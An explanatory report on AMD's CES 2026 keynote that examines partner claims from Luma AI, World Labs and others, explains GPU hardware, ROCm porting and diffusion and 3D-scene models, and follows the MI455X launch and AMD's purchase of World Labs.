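# The partners and the education pledge in AMD's CES 2026 keynote

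## What did AMD's partners say on stage, and which chips did they mean?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for data centres, personal computers, game consoles and machines such as robots and spacecraft. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, gave the opening keynote of CES, the Consumer Technology Association's electronics trade show in Las Vegas, on 5 January 2026. The two-hour talk began at about 6:30 p.m. in the Palazzo Ballroom of the Venetian hotel. Nvidia and Intel, AMD's main rivals, had given presentations earlier that day.

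Su took "you ain't seen nothing yet" as her theme and devoted the evening to AI. She estimated that the world had about 100 zettaflops of computing capacity for AI in 2025 and would need more than 10 yottaflops within five years, a hundredfold rise (one yottaflop is 10²⁴ calculations per second). She argued that only AMD makes the full range of chips needed for this, and she invited customers on stage to describe how they used AMD's chips.

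OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke first, and eight other companies each sent a speaker. Amit Jain, co-founder and chief executive of Luma AI, spoke about models that generate video. Ramin Hasani, co-founder and chief executive of Liquid AI, also spoke. His company, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds small models for PCs and other devices. Fei-Fei Li, co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, showed software that turns a few photographs into a three-dimensional scene. A panel on medicine followed, with Sean McClain, founder and chief executive of the drug-design company Absci; Jacob Thaysen, chief executive of Illumina, which makes DNA sequencers; and Ola Engkvist, head of molecular AI at the drug maker AstraZeneca. Daniele Pucci, co-founder and chief executive of Generative Bionics, unveiled a humanoid robot, and John Couluris, senior vice president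 of Lunar Permanence at the space company Blue Origin, described a Moon lander. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, joined the segment where Su announced $150 million for AI education.

Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), is the fullest record of what the partners said, but it has errors that matter to anyone quoting it. It attributes lines spoken by Hasani, McClain and Kratsios to Brockman. Two live reports, Engadget's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AMD's CES 2026 Keynote Liveblog* (2026), identify the speakers correctly. The transcript also gives the chip running Li's model as an "MI30025X", which does not exist. zhangxinyue (2026), reporting on the keynote for TMTPost, identified it as AMD's MI325X.

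### The kinds of chip

A computer's central processor (CPU) has relatively few but powerful cores that can each work through long, varied sequences of instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) has many more, simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on different numbers at once. GPUs do most of the computation in AI because running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers.

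AMD sells its data-centre GPUs under the name Instinct. The relevant chips, from oldest to newest, are the MI300X, MI325X, MI355X and MI455X. Su held up the MI455X in public for the first time that evening. *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford, AMD and the University of California, San Diego, describes the MI355X as 256 processors spread over eight small dies, with 288 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's competing B200 has 180 gigabytes and the same peak memory bandwidth as the MI355X, 8 terabytes a second. Capacity matters because an AI model's parameters, the numbers it has learned, have to fit in GPU memory. If a model is too large for one GPU, engineers must split it across several. Jain, Li and McClain all gave memory as a reason for wanting newer AMD chips. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, and AMD's Helios rack joins 72 of these chips into one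 system with 31 terabytes. Su said that Helios would launch later in 2026.

Data-centre GPUs depend on CPUs to prepare and supply their data. In Helios, one of AMD's EPYC server CPUs serves four GPUs. EPYC chips also do a lot of computing without GPUs, and Thaysen said Illumina uses them in its sequencers.

A laptop lacks the power and cooling for an Instinct GPU. AMD's Ryzen AI processors combine CPU cores, a small GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power block of circuits that does only the arithmetic of neural networks. In its press release for the keynote, AMD (2026) rated the NPU of the new Ryzen AI 400 series at 60 trillion operations a second. A footnote defines that figure as the maximum "in an optimal scenario", so it doesn't show how fast any given model will run. Tech Edition's *AMD expands AI and gaming portfolio at CES 2026* (2026) reported that the Ryzen AI Embedded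 line puts the same three parts on one chip for cars, factory equipment and robots.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains many small logic blocks with switchable wiring between them. An engineer loads a design that makes the chip behave like a circuit built for one task, and can replace that design later. FPGAs suit work that repeatedly puts a steady stream of data through the same steps. Thaysen named FPGAs and EPYC as the AMD chips in Illumina's machines.

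AMD's Versal chips combine this rewirable logic with ordinary processor cores and, in some models, engines for AI arithmetic. Couluris spoke on stage of "the Versal II", and AMD (2026) gave the full name as Versal AI Edge Gen 2 in a later article on its space business. AMD rates that family at up to 184 trillion AI operations a second, with more than 500,000 lookup tables, the basic blocks of its logic. On a spacecraft, one such chip can replace several others, which saves weight and power.

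Most of the claims from the stage concern either training or inference. In training, a computer passes a large body of data through a model many times and adjusts the model's parameters after each small batch. Inference is the use of the finished model. For example, a customer asks for a video, and the GPU calculates one from parameters that no longer change. Training is a long job that a company repeats when it wants a better model, whereas the cost of inference grows with every request. A chip may do well at one and poorly at the other. When Jain said that AMD hardware handles 60% of Luma's inference, he did not say where Luma trains its models.

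### From CUDA to ROCm

GPUs run small programs called kernels, each of which loads data, performs a calculation and writes the result to memory. For most of the past decade, AI developers wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which works only on Nvidia's chips. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, an open collection of compilers, libraries and drivers. Its programming interface, HIP, closely copies CUDA, and its functions mostly take the same inputs in the same order.

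That resemblance can make the first step of moving code to AMD quick. The developers of Octopus, a program that simulates electrons in matter, added AMD support largely by defining substitutes for the CUDA names, as they explain in *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026). Most AI companies have even less to do because they write in PyTorch, a Python toolkit whose AMD version includes its own kernels. According to AMD's *Reprogramming Discovery*, a PyTorch program that specifies a "cuda" device will run on an AMD GPU without changes to its Python code.

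Speed is harder to carry over. Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Vendor Gap*, translated kernels for particle-physics data from CUDA to HIP and found that irregular ones ran five to ten times slower on AMD's hardware than on Nvidia's, although the source code looked identical. The slowdown comes from how GPUs group threads into bundles that execute each instruction together, with 32 threads per bundle on an Nvidia chip and 64 on the AMD chips in the study. When a condition sends threads in the same bundle down different paths, some have to wait, which leaves more capacity idle in a bundle of 64. Scattered memory reads cause similar delays, since up to 64 threads may each be waiting for a different address. The physicists recovered the lost speed by rewriting the kernels to move conditions out of the inner loops, fetch four numbers in one read, and keep fewer values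 in use at a time.

The matrix multiplications in AI models are far more regular than physics data, which is unusually ragged, but Hu and colleagues found large performance gaps there too. On the MI355X, two existing kernels for one step in training a language model reached only 30% and 24% of the best speed the researchers knew to be possible. They write that the fastest AMD kernels come from a handful of experts who work in raw assembly code, the lowest level of programming, and who cannot cover every kind of model. Their own toolkit matched or beat the hand-written code on several common tasks, which suggests that the shortfall was in the software and the chip could run faster. AI agents may take over part of this work. *AMDKernelVault*, a September 2026 paper, describes datasets for training agents to optimise AMD kernels. The researchers who collected the kernels had to discard those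 that relied on the quirks of a particular device.

AMD (2025) reported that three models from AstraZeneca, one of the keynote partners, had moved from Nvidia GPUs to the MI300X "with no code changes or extra engineering effort". One was SemlaFlow, which generates three-dimensional structures of molecules. Neralla and Sampaio (2025) gave the engineers' account of that move in *Optimizing Drug Discovery Tools on AMD MI300X Part 2*. They replaced one CUDA package with its ROCm equivalent. The training script then got stuck while preparing molecules on an early version of ROCm, but a newer version fixed the problem. PyTorch's compiler, which speeds up a model by merging its operations, failed with the original settings and needed different ones. In the end, one pass through the training data took 5.14 minutes, down from 12.57.

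The model did run almost at once, but making it run well took a good deal of engineering. The improvement is measured against the first run on AMD's own chip, and the figures contain no comparison with Nvidia. Some of the saving came from switching off a step that averages the model's parameters after each batch, which would save time on any GPU.

Jain said on stage that Luma did "a bunch of engineering" when it started working with AMD in 2024, but that almost any workload now runs without it. Jake Roach, who covered the talk for Tom's Hardware, wrote that this was not what he had heard about ROCm, though he agreed that it had improved massively in recent months. Li said that part of World Labs' model was running on the MI325X in under a week, and that a few more weeks of work made it over four times faster.

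### The claims, company by company

The table follows the order of the keynote and gives the position as the speakers described it in January 2026, according to Rev.

| Company | AMD product named | Task | Number or date given | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma AI | Instinct GPUs; MI455X to follow | Inference for video models | 60% of inference runs on AMD | Present use; a tenfold expansion in 2026 is a plan |
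| Liquid AI | Ryzen AI CPUs, GPUs and NPUs | Running small language, vision and audio models on a PC | LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters, out that day | Present product; its successor, LFM3, is a plan |
| World Labs | Instinct MI325X, ROCm | Generating frames of a 3D scene in real time | More than four times faster after a few weeks | Test |
| Absci | MI355X, as the next step | Screening possible drugs by computer | Over a million screened in a day | Present use; the MI355X is a plan |
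| Illumina | FPGAs and EPYC CPUs | Processing data in DNA sequencers | None for the chips; the sequencers' data output exceeds YouTube's each day | Present use |
| AstraZeneca | None | Scaling up models that propose drug molecules | Candidate drugs 50% faster | Present use of AI; joint development with AMD |
| Generative Bionics | Ryzen AI Embedded, Versal AI Edge | Sensing and control on board a humanoid robot | Manufacture from the second half of 2026 | Plan |
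| Blue Origin | Versal, second generation | Flight computer for the MK2 Moon lander | Astronauts on the Moon as early as 2028 | Test of development computers; the landing is a plan |

Some of these projects sounded further along on stage. Pucci said the robot, GENE.01, was ready for release "right now", whereas AMD (2026) calls it a "platform concept" in its recap. Couluris said the flight computers were already flying, by which he meant in a test vehicle; his engineers had spent the holidays simulating Moon landings. Adhimi had reported Absci's plan to use MI355X GPUs in Oracle's cloud before the keynote, in *Absci, Oracle and AMD collaborate on AI drug discovery*.

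### How much a testimonial can establish

All eight companies in the table had probably at least begun working with AMD's products, since an executive who names a chip and a task in front of customers and competitors is unlikely to have invented both. The dates are also useful, because anyone can check later whether a robot went into production or a model came out. Jain's 60% is specific enough to check, but only Luma has the records to do so.

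The speakers offered very little evidence on whether AMD's chips were better or cheaper than the alternatives. Li reported a fourfold gain in speed but gave neither World Labs' starting speed nor the same model's speed on an Nvidia GPU, so the model might still run slower on AMD's chips. McClain gave a figure of a million drugs a day, but not the number of GPUs used or an earlier daily total. Engkvist's 50% compares AstraZeneca's new way of working with its old one, and the chip is only one part of that change. Jain said Luma's total cost of ownership on AMD (the full cost of buying or renting the hardware and running it) was some of the best the company had seen, but he quoted no price.

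The meaning of a performance figure depends heavily on its baseline. For example, Su said that the MI500 series, due in 2027, would bring a thousandfold increase in AI performance over four years. According to a footnote in AMD's press release, that figure compares the projected theoretical peak of a whole MI500 rack with that of an MI300X platform, a much smaller unit, so part of the increase comes from counting more chips. AMD's guests gave their own figures in conversation, without footnotes to explain the conditions.

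AMD chose the speakers, and it would hardly have invited a company that had tried ROCm and gone back to Nvidia. Some of the guests were also more than customers. McClain mentioned on stage that AMD had invested in Absci about a year earlier, and World Labs (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had agreed to become part of AMD.

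## Why does Luma AI run its video models on AMD chips?

Luma AI uses AMD's GPUs mainly to run finished models, because even a short video takes a lot of computation and the company has to keep the cost of each clip down. Amit Jain, its chief executive, said Luma chose AMD in early 2024. In Rev's transcript, Su recalls that Jain phoned to say Luma needed computing power, and that she thought she could help.

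### What Luma makes

Luma sells software that creates and edits video, images and sound, mostly to advertising agencies, film-makers and other creative businesses. Its main video model in January was Ray3, which Jain called the first video model that can reason and the first to generate 4K video in high dynamic range, a format with a wider span of brightness than ordinary video. Customers mostly experimented with Luma's models in 2025, but Jain said that by the end of the year some were using them on projects as large as a 90-minute feature film.

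Those customers wanted more control over the result than they could get by rewording a prompt. To give them that control, Luma offered Ray3 Modify, which edits footage from a camera or from another AI model. For example, an actor can perform a scene in a bare room, and the model will keep the movement and timing while replacing the costume and set. Jain also previewed agents that take a script and work through its characters, settings and shots with the user, but said this was "not script to a movie".

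Luma has since made the agents the most prominent part of its business. On its home page, *Luma is your creative partner*, the company offers agents that research, generate and refine material across video, images, audio and text, and promises "Fifty variants by end of day". In May 2026 Luma made Uni-1.1, a model meant to keep a brand's style consistent, available for use in other companies' software. It released Ray3.2, which gives finer control over individual frames, on 9 June. A week later it released Skills, which lets users save a creative workflow and run it again. Luma also started a production company, Innovative Dreams, with the studio Wonder Project.

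Luma AI's customers include the advertising groups Dentsu, Publicis and Serviceplan and the carmaker Mazda, though it's unclear how much each one buys. At CES, Jain predicted that video models would simulate fluid flows, help design rocket engines and let a home robot rehearse a task in images before trying it. The company now has an Open Physical AI Lab for research on AI that acts in the physical world, but it still sells creative work.

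### How a diffusion model turns noise into frames

Most video generators use a method called diffusion, and Jain said that Luma's upcoming models would use a form of it. Developers first train a network called an autoencoder to compress video into a much smaller grid of numbers, known as latents, and to rebuild the frames from them. The grid is typically eight times smaller than the video in height and width and four times smaller in time. They then cut the grid into small blocks, and each block becomes one token.

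A 10-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If each frame measures 832 by 480 pixels, compression reduces the clip to 60 grids of 104 by 60, and turning each two-by-two block into a token gives 93,600 tokens. This is close to Jain's figure of "about 100,000 tokens easily" for a 10-second video, so his figure fits a clip of fairly modest resolution. Ray3 may compress its video differently, but any design of this kind needs more tokens at higher resolution.

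To train the main network, the developers add random noise to the latents of real videos. In one common version of the method, x stands for the clean latents and ε for a grid of random numbers of the same shape. The noisy version is

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

where t runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives x_t, the value of t and a caption, and has to predict v = ε − x, the direction that leads from the video to the noise. The training program measures the error and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. After a very large number of examples, the network can estimate that direction for a video that never existed.

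Generation runs the process backwards:

1. The computer turns the user's description into numbers the network can use, and fills a grid of latents with pure noise, so t = 1.
2. The network processes the whole grid and predicts v.
3. The computer moves the grid a small step the other way: x_(t−h) = x_t − hv. With 50 equal steps, h is 0.02.
4. It repeats the prediction and the step until t reaches 0. The early steps mostly settle the layout and the movement, and the later ones fill in texture.
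5. The autoencoder turns the finished latents into frames.

All the frames therefore take shape together. A mechanism called attention compares each token with every other, which helps a coat stay the same colour from the first frame to the last. This takes a lot of computation, because 100,000 tokens make 10 billion pairs in each attention layer at every step, and a clip twice as long makes four times as many. The "auto-regressive diffusion" that Jain mentioned reduces the computation by generating a video in consecutive chunks, each guided by the earlier ones. The GPU then has to keep data about the earlier chunks in memory.

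Jain did not explain how Ray3 Modify works. A common way to edit video with diffusion is to add some noise to the latents of the existing footage and start generating from there. Adding more noise lets the model change more of the scene.

According to Jain, Ray3 can "think first in pixels and latents" and decide whether what it is about to generate is good, whereas an ordinary diffusion model starts directly on the final clip and delivers the result unchecked. This seems to mean that Ray3 makes a rough version, checks it, and can change course before the GPU generates the full clip. Such a check could help with a request like "a glass falls off the table and breaks", where every frame may look right even though the events are in the wrong order. Jain gave no figure for how often it catches a mistake. Any discarded drafts also add to the computation required.

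### What 100,000 tokens cost

Jain said a 10-second video has 100,000 tokens, compared with 200 to 300 for a chatbot's reply. He concluded that Luma could not serve all the demand it had unless its running costs were low.

The ratio is only a rough guide to the amount of computing. A chatbot puts each token of its reply through the network about once, whereas a diffusion model puts the whole grid through at every step. For a video of 100,000 tokens, 50 steps means processing 5 million tokens. If the two models were the same size, the video would take roughly 17,000 to 25,000 times as much computing as the reply, not counting the extra computing for attention over such a long sequence. But 200 to 300 tokens is a short answer by current standards. A chatbot that reasons at length may produce 10,000 tokens, and the video then has only ten times as many.

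The most direct way to reduce computation is to use fewer steps. Luma has published technical reports on two methods for this, Inductive Moment Matching in March 2025 and Terminal Velocity Matching in November 2025. Both train a model to reach a good result in a few large steps. At four steps, the same clip would need 400,000 passes instead of 5 million. These savings apply to any maker's GPU, so they don't favour AMD, but they affect how much hardware Luma has to buy or rent.

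For a given model, the cost of a clip is the hourly cost of the GPUs multiplied by the hours they take to generate it. Suppose one GPU is 20% slower than another but costs 30% less per hour. Each clip takes 25% longer but costs 12.5% less. An advertising agency that has ordered fifty variants by the end of the day will probably not mind the wait. A company in Luma's position can therefore do well with a slower chip if the discount is large enough. Jain's praise for Luma's total cost of ownership on AMD is consistent with this.

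Memory affects the cost too, because the latents and intermediate results for all those tokens take up space alongside the model's parameters. In a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, the parameters alone would fill 200 gigabytes. That fits in the MI355X's 288 gigabytes but not in the 180 of Nvidia's B200. The B200's owner would have to store the model in a less precise format or split it over two GPUs, which would then spend part of their time exchanging data. Memory needs grow when a model handles text, images and sound along with video, as Jain said Luma's next ones would.

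A chip's arithmetic speed also tends to limit video generation, while its memory speed often limits chat. To write a reply, a GPU has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every new token, although it can share each read among several users. To generate video, it reads them once per step and applies them to 100,000 tokens. The difference matters for Luma because AMD has tested its new chips mostly on chatbots.

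### What the 60% leaves out

The hardware site ServeTheHome, reporting live from the keynote, also quoted Jain as saying that 60% of Luma's inference runs on AMD, so the number is not one of the transcript's errors. Its meaning is less certain because Jain could have been counting clips, tokens, hours of GPU time or spending, and each would give a different share. For instance, if AMD chips took longer per clip than Nvidia chips, AMD's share of the hours would be higher than its share of the clips.

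Jain did not say which chips handle the other 40% or which ones Luma uses to train its models. A company can easily use one maker's chips for training and another's for inference. For inference, each customer's request is a separate job for one GPU or a small group, so engineers can move one model to AMD, watch how it performs, and send the traffic back if something breaks. Training ties large numbers of GPUs together for weeks and needs extra kernels to compute the corrections to the parameters. It also depends heavily on the connections between GPUs, and AMD had no system that joined a whole rack of them until Helios. Luma may well still train on Nvidia's hardware.

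The claim that almost any workload now runs on AMD "out of the box" also needs some qualification. Researchers at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, use ROCm every day on the MI300X, MI325X and MI355X, and they say they report more bugs than anyone else every quarter. They also praise several AMD engineers for dealing with those reports quickly. Luma had been working with AMD's software teams for almost two years by the keynote, so AMD had probably fixed many of the bugs that affected Luma's models. A new customer with an unusual model might have more trouble.

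### The MI455X arrives

AMD launched the MI455X and the Helios rack at its Advancing AI event in San Francisco on 23 July. Jain and Fei-Fei Li had both been waiting for the MI455X. Helios was already in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026).

AMD appears to have kept to that schedule, and to Su's promise in January of a launch within the year. On 3 November, Su told financial analysts that the MI455X had shipped in volume in the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). The server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*), and Su expected HPE, Dell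 and Lenovo to follow by the end of the year. Much of the growth will come later, as OpenAI plans to speed up its deployments throughout 2027.

A Helios rack costs $5 million to $5.5 million, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*. That comes to about $69,000 to $76,000 for each of the 72 GPUs, including each GPU's share of the processors, networking and cooling. AMD doesn't publish a price per GPU. Companies can rent time on a rack instead of buying one, and Helios customers include cloud providers such as Oracle, Vultr and TensorWave.

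XPU.pub's technical article *Ain't Too Proud* gives the makers' specifications for the new GPU and its predecessor. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

| Specification | MI355X | MI455X | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic with 4-bit numbers | 10.1 petaflops | 40.26 petaflops | 4 times |
| Memory | 288 GB | 432 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 8.0 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 2.9 times |
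| Bandwidth to other GPUs in the system | 1.07 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3.4 times |

The new chip also runs threads in bundles of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, instead of 64. The larger bundles helped to slow Osborne and colleagues' translated kernels, so code written for Nvidia should lose less speed on the new chip. Kernels already tuned for bundles of 64 may need more work.

### How much faster is it?

In January Su promised that the MI455X would deliver up to ten times the performance of the MI355X. *AAI 2026* (2026), AMD's press release for the launch event, puts the MI455X's token throughput at 34 times that of the MI355X. AMD's laboratory produced that figure in the month of the launch from measurements and calculations, using the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash and 4-bit numbers.

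XPU.pub puts the gain at between 4 and 34 times, with the largest gains where each user receives tokens at a high rate. To serve each user very quickly, a GPU has to give up most of the efficiency it gets from handling many users together. The older chip probably has little throughput left under those conditions, which makes the ratio between the two chips large. Cost per token falls by a factor of at most 18, about half the peak gain in speed.

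In a later test, in October, AMD measured 21,333 tokens a second per MI455X GPU on the language model DeepSeek-R1, using the rules of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. AMD says this is up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for its newest system, the Vera Rubin rack. Peddie points out that AMD ran the test itself and did not submit the result to MLPerf. The test also used the benchmark's offline mode, which measures total output when nobody is waiting for a reply. That mode is a poor guide to performance in a live chatbot, but it is closer to the work of a company that makes videos in batches.

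AMD's claim about cost is weaker. The company says Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, but that figure is based on estimated throughput and projected hourly prices, according to AMD's footnote. The makers' specifications don't show a clear winner either. XPU.pub lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 50 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, ahead of AMD's 40, while StorageReview lists it at 35, behind AMD. StorageReview cautions that these are advertised peaks and that the speeds customers get may differ.

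Another reason for Luma to be cautious is that all these tests used language models. The 34-fold gain comes from delivering tokens to each user at high speed, one after another, and a diffusion model that works on 100,000 tokens together has no real equivalent. Arithmetic speed tends to limit video models, so the fourfold rise in peak arithmetic is probably a better first guess at their speedup. AMD calculated that rise from specifications and limits it to "key low-precision formats", so a video model that needs more precise numbers may gain less. Better connections between GPUs could also help a model too large for one chip. Timing Ray3.2 on both chip generations would show the actual gain, but only Luma and its partners can do that.

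On 12 November, AMD introduced the MI450X, which has the same core computing power and memory bandwidth as the MI455X but less memory, at 288 gigabytes. According to Peddie, a model that fits in that memory will run on either chip, with a lower capital cost on the MI450X. Jain called the MI455X's memory, along with the rest of the Helios system, "essential" for Luma's world simulation models. If those models fit in 288 gigabytes, Luma will have a cheaper option than it had when he spoke.

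### Ten times what?

Jain said that Luma would expand its partnership with AMD in 2026 "to a tune of about 10 times what we have done before". He then turned to the MI455X without saying whether he meant chips, computing power or money. Each MI455X has four times the peak computing power of an MI355X. If Luma had been using the MI355X, two and a half times as many of the new GPUs would give it ten times the peak computing power, and ten times as many would give it forty times. Jain did not give Luma's starting point either, so even a tenfold increase might be a small order by AMD's standards.

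AMD has not announced a Helios order from Luma. In July AMD said that nine named companies "and others" had chosen the system, and Luma was not one of the nine. According to Kovar, the five lead customers that Su listed in November did not include Luma either. The expansion may still have gone ahead, because a company of Luma's size would more likely rent GPUs than buy racks, and AMD would then count the cloud provider as its customer. Luma could, for example, rent from Humain, a Saudi AI company that has invested in Luma and is on AMD's July list.

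The MI455X began shipping in volume only in the third quarter, and the first racks went to some of the largest buyers in the industry. Any growth in Luma's use of AMD before the summer must therefore have come from older chips, most likely the MI355X or its predecessors. Luma could have used the MI455X, which Jain was eager to get, only in the last few months of 2026.

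## What did World Labs run on AMD chips, and why did AMD buy it?

By the time of the keynote, World Labs was running at least one model on AMD's GPUs, a network that draws a new picture of a scene whenever the user moves. AMD bought the company in November 2026 for about $8.2 billion in stock. Su's main reason was that people who build new kinds of models can help AMD decide what its future chips should do.

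Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner. She is best known for ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs that helped make modern AI possible. World Labs works on what she calls spatial intelligence, which people use to find their way from a hotel room to a coffee shop. Li wants computers to have something close to it, so that they can build a 3D scene from a few pictures and eventually act in it.

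Li described two systems on stage that were easy to confuse. Marble builds a lasting 3D scene from a few images. A separate frame model generates views of a scene in real time, and her speed figures for AMD chips are for this second model.

### Marble builds the scene once

Li first showed a hobbit world that Marble had made from a handful of images, then a model of AMD's Silicon Valley office. Her team had photographed the office with ordinary phones over the holidays. Marble turned the photos into a 3D model with windows, doors and furniture at the right scale, then redecorated it in several styles while keeping the layout. The team had done the same with the Venetian hotel the day before. Li said that work like this would traditionally take months and now takes minutes.

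Marble stores a scene as Gaussian splats, according to a World Labs post on X quoted in *RTFM* on mike-gold.pages.dev. A splat is a soft, coloured blob in space, defined by the position of its centre, its length along three axes, its rotation, its colour and its opacity. A simple version uses 14 numbers per splat, so a scene of two million splats would take up about 112 megabytes at four bytes per number. Many versions store extra numbers that let the colour change with the viewing angle, which helps with shiny surfaces.

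The blob is densest in the middle and fades outwards along a bell curve. At an offset d from the centre, its opacity is

α = o · exp(−½ dᵀS⁻¹d)

where o is the opacity at the centre and S is a matrix that holds the blob's size and direction. To draw a picture, the computer projects every blob onto the screen, sorts them by distance, and blends them from front to back. With c for colour, a pixel comes out as

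C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Suppose a red splat with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with an opacity of 0.5. The pixel gets 60% of its colour from the red splat, 20% from the blue one, and the remaining 20% from whatever is behind them.

Once the splats exist, an ordinary laptop can draw them many times a second without a neural network, and World Labs' Spark software streams them to a web browser. Objects such as chairs also stay in the same place when the user walks away and comes back, because the file still has the same splats in it.

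Making the splats is the hard part. The usual method starts with dozens or hundreds of photographs taken from all sides, and a computer adjusts the splats until pictures drawn from them match the photographs. Three photographs are too few for this method because they don't show surfaces such as the back of the sofa. Marble, which also accepts text, video and rough 3D layouts, uses a generative model to fill the gaps. Li said it predicts what is behind objects, but she didn't explain how it produces the splats. The parts of AMD's office that nobody photographed are therefore guesses, even if they look convincing.

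### The frame model draws every view afresh

Li described the other system as a real-time generative frame model. She almost certainly meant RTFM, short for Real-Time Frame Model, which World Labs had released as a research preview less than three months earlier. She called it "part of our model", and Contrary Research's *World Labs* reports that the company integrated RTFM into Marble in October 2025. But World Labs said in a post on X at the time of the release that RTFM differs from Marble, and that it was interested in how ideas from the two might connect. The two were probably separate in October and may have become more closely linked by January.

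RTFM stores no splats or other 3D shapes. In World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), the company calls it a learned renderer: a network that takes in pictures of a place and produces pictures of the same place from elsewhere. It works roughly like this:

1. The user moves the camera. The program notes the camera's new pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces.
2. The program looks through its stored frames, each of which has a pose too, and picks out those near the new one. At the start it has only the images that the user supplied.
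3. The network converts those frames into an internal set of numbers called the KV cache, which serves as its description of the surroundings.
4. It generates a new frame by diffusion, as video generators do. Attention lets it draw on the cache at each step, so that the new view agrees with the old ones.
5. The finished frame appears on the user's screen and can guide later frames.

World Labs trained the network on a large amount of video to predict the next frame from earlier ones. In the process, the network learned effects such as reflections and shadows, which programmers of conventional 3D software have to write rules for. When the user supplies many pictures, the network mostly fills in the gaps between them, but it has to invent more when there are few.

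Most frame-by-frame models compare each new frame with all the previous ones, so each frame takes more computation than the last, and eventually the program has to drop earlier frames. RTFM uses the poses to look up only the frames near where the user is standing. If someone leaves a kitchen, spends an hour in the garden and comes back, the program fetches the kitchen frames again. World Labs calls this "context juggling" and says the world will never be forgotten. It published no test of how closely the kitchen matches its earlier appearance when the user returns.

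Real-time generation takes far more computing than splats do. World Labs estimated that a standard video design would need over 100,000 tokens a second to produce an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames a second. Each second would use about as many tokens as Jain gave for an entire 10-second clip at Luma AI. An hour would take at least 360 million tokens, and a model without a technique like context juggling would have to keep most of them in its context. World Labs wrote that this was neither feasible nor affordable on 2025 hardware, so it designed RTFM to need less computing.

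Speed also matters differently for World Labs than for Luma. An agency can wait a minute for a finished clip, but walking around a scene becomes unpleasant if the picture takes a second to follow the user's hand, even if the GPU is producing plenty of frames for other people.

### What the fourfold gain leaves out

Li said the frame model was running on the MI325X in under a week and became four times faster in the weeks after. Both figures are plausible. AstraZeneca's SemlaFlow also took little time to get running and longer to tune.

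The fourfold figure is relative to the model's own first version on AMD chips. First versions are usually slow, and this one was likely to be, because World Labs had designed RTFM to run on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU from 2022. The company said it had carefully optimised every part of the software that runs the model. Some of that work would have been lost in the move to AMD, so much of the improvement may have been recovering speed the model already had on Nvidia's chip.

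World Labs has not published enough to show whether RTFM ran faster on the AMD chip than on the H100. It gave no frame rate for the H100 and said only that RTFM ran at "interactive framerates". Suppose the AMD version went from 3 frames a second to 12, which would fit Li's statement. It would then be faster than an H100 running at 10 frames a second but still slower than one running at 15.

Even if the MI325X matched the H100, the result would not be very impressive, because the MI325X came out about two years later, has 256 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and can read it almost twice as fast. Nvidia's H200 or the newer B200 would be a fairer comparison. The extra memory may not have helped RTFM much, since a model built for one H100 has to fit in 80 gigabytes, although a server could use the remaining memory to hold more frames or serve more users.

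Li also didn't say how the teams got the gain. Better kernels would improve AMD's software, and other customers might benefit too. But engineers can also speed up a diffusion model by using fewer steps to remove the noise, or by storing its numbers less precisely. Both changes work on any GPU and can make the picture worse. Li didn't say whether the fast version looked as good as the slow one.

The episode is better evidence of how much work it takes to run a model on AMD's chips than of how fast the chips are. A small company got a new and unusual kind of model working on them and made it much faster within weeks. Few people would have expected that of ROCm some years earlier. But World Labs had more help than most customers would get, because it worked directly with AMD's engineers and AMD was already a shareholder. Neither Li nor Su mentioned the shareholding during their conversation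 on stage.

### Atlas joins the two approaches

On 1 September 2026 World Labs announced Atlas, a much larger model that makes both pictures and 3D shapes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", and each word refers to a separate design choice.

It's multimodal because it handles text, images, camera poses and depth maps, with video treated as a sequence of images. A depth map records how far away the object in each pixel is. If the camera is at position p and a pixel looks out along direction r, an object at distance d lies at the point

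X = p + d·r

Applying this to every pixel turns a flat picture into a cloud of 3D points. So Atlas can produce a view, as RTFM does, and also supply the geometry that a game or robot simulation needs.

Autoregressive means that Atlas produces one item at a time, each based on everything before it, much as a chatbot produces words. It makes each item using the version of diffusion described earlier for video models. The transformer is the type of network, which language models also use. It consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suits AMD because engineers have put most of their work on ROCm into that kind of calculation. World Labs says that Atlas can also use many of the methods developed for running chatbots cheaply.

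Every image given to Atlas has a position in 3D space. A user can put two unrelated photographs some distance apart, and Atlas will generate doorways and halls to connect them. World Labs also says that "the more it sees, the less it imagines", and gives the example of an aerial view of a garden and its surroundings. When Atlas makes the view from a single photograph taken at ground level, the garden is accurate and everything else is made up. With a second photograph, the view includes the real cottage next door, but the main house is still made up. With a third, the whole scene is accurate.

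A robot trained in a simulation of a particular warehouse could learn the wrong route if the simulation includes a wall that doesn't exist, though such made-up details do no harm in a film. Atlas accepts over a hundred images of one place, and anyone using it for robots would be wise to supply plenty.
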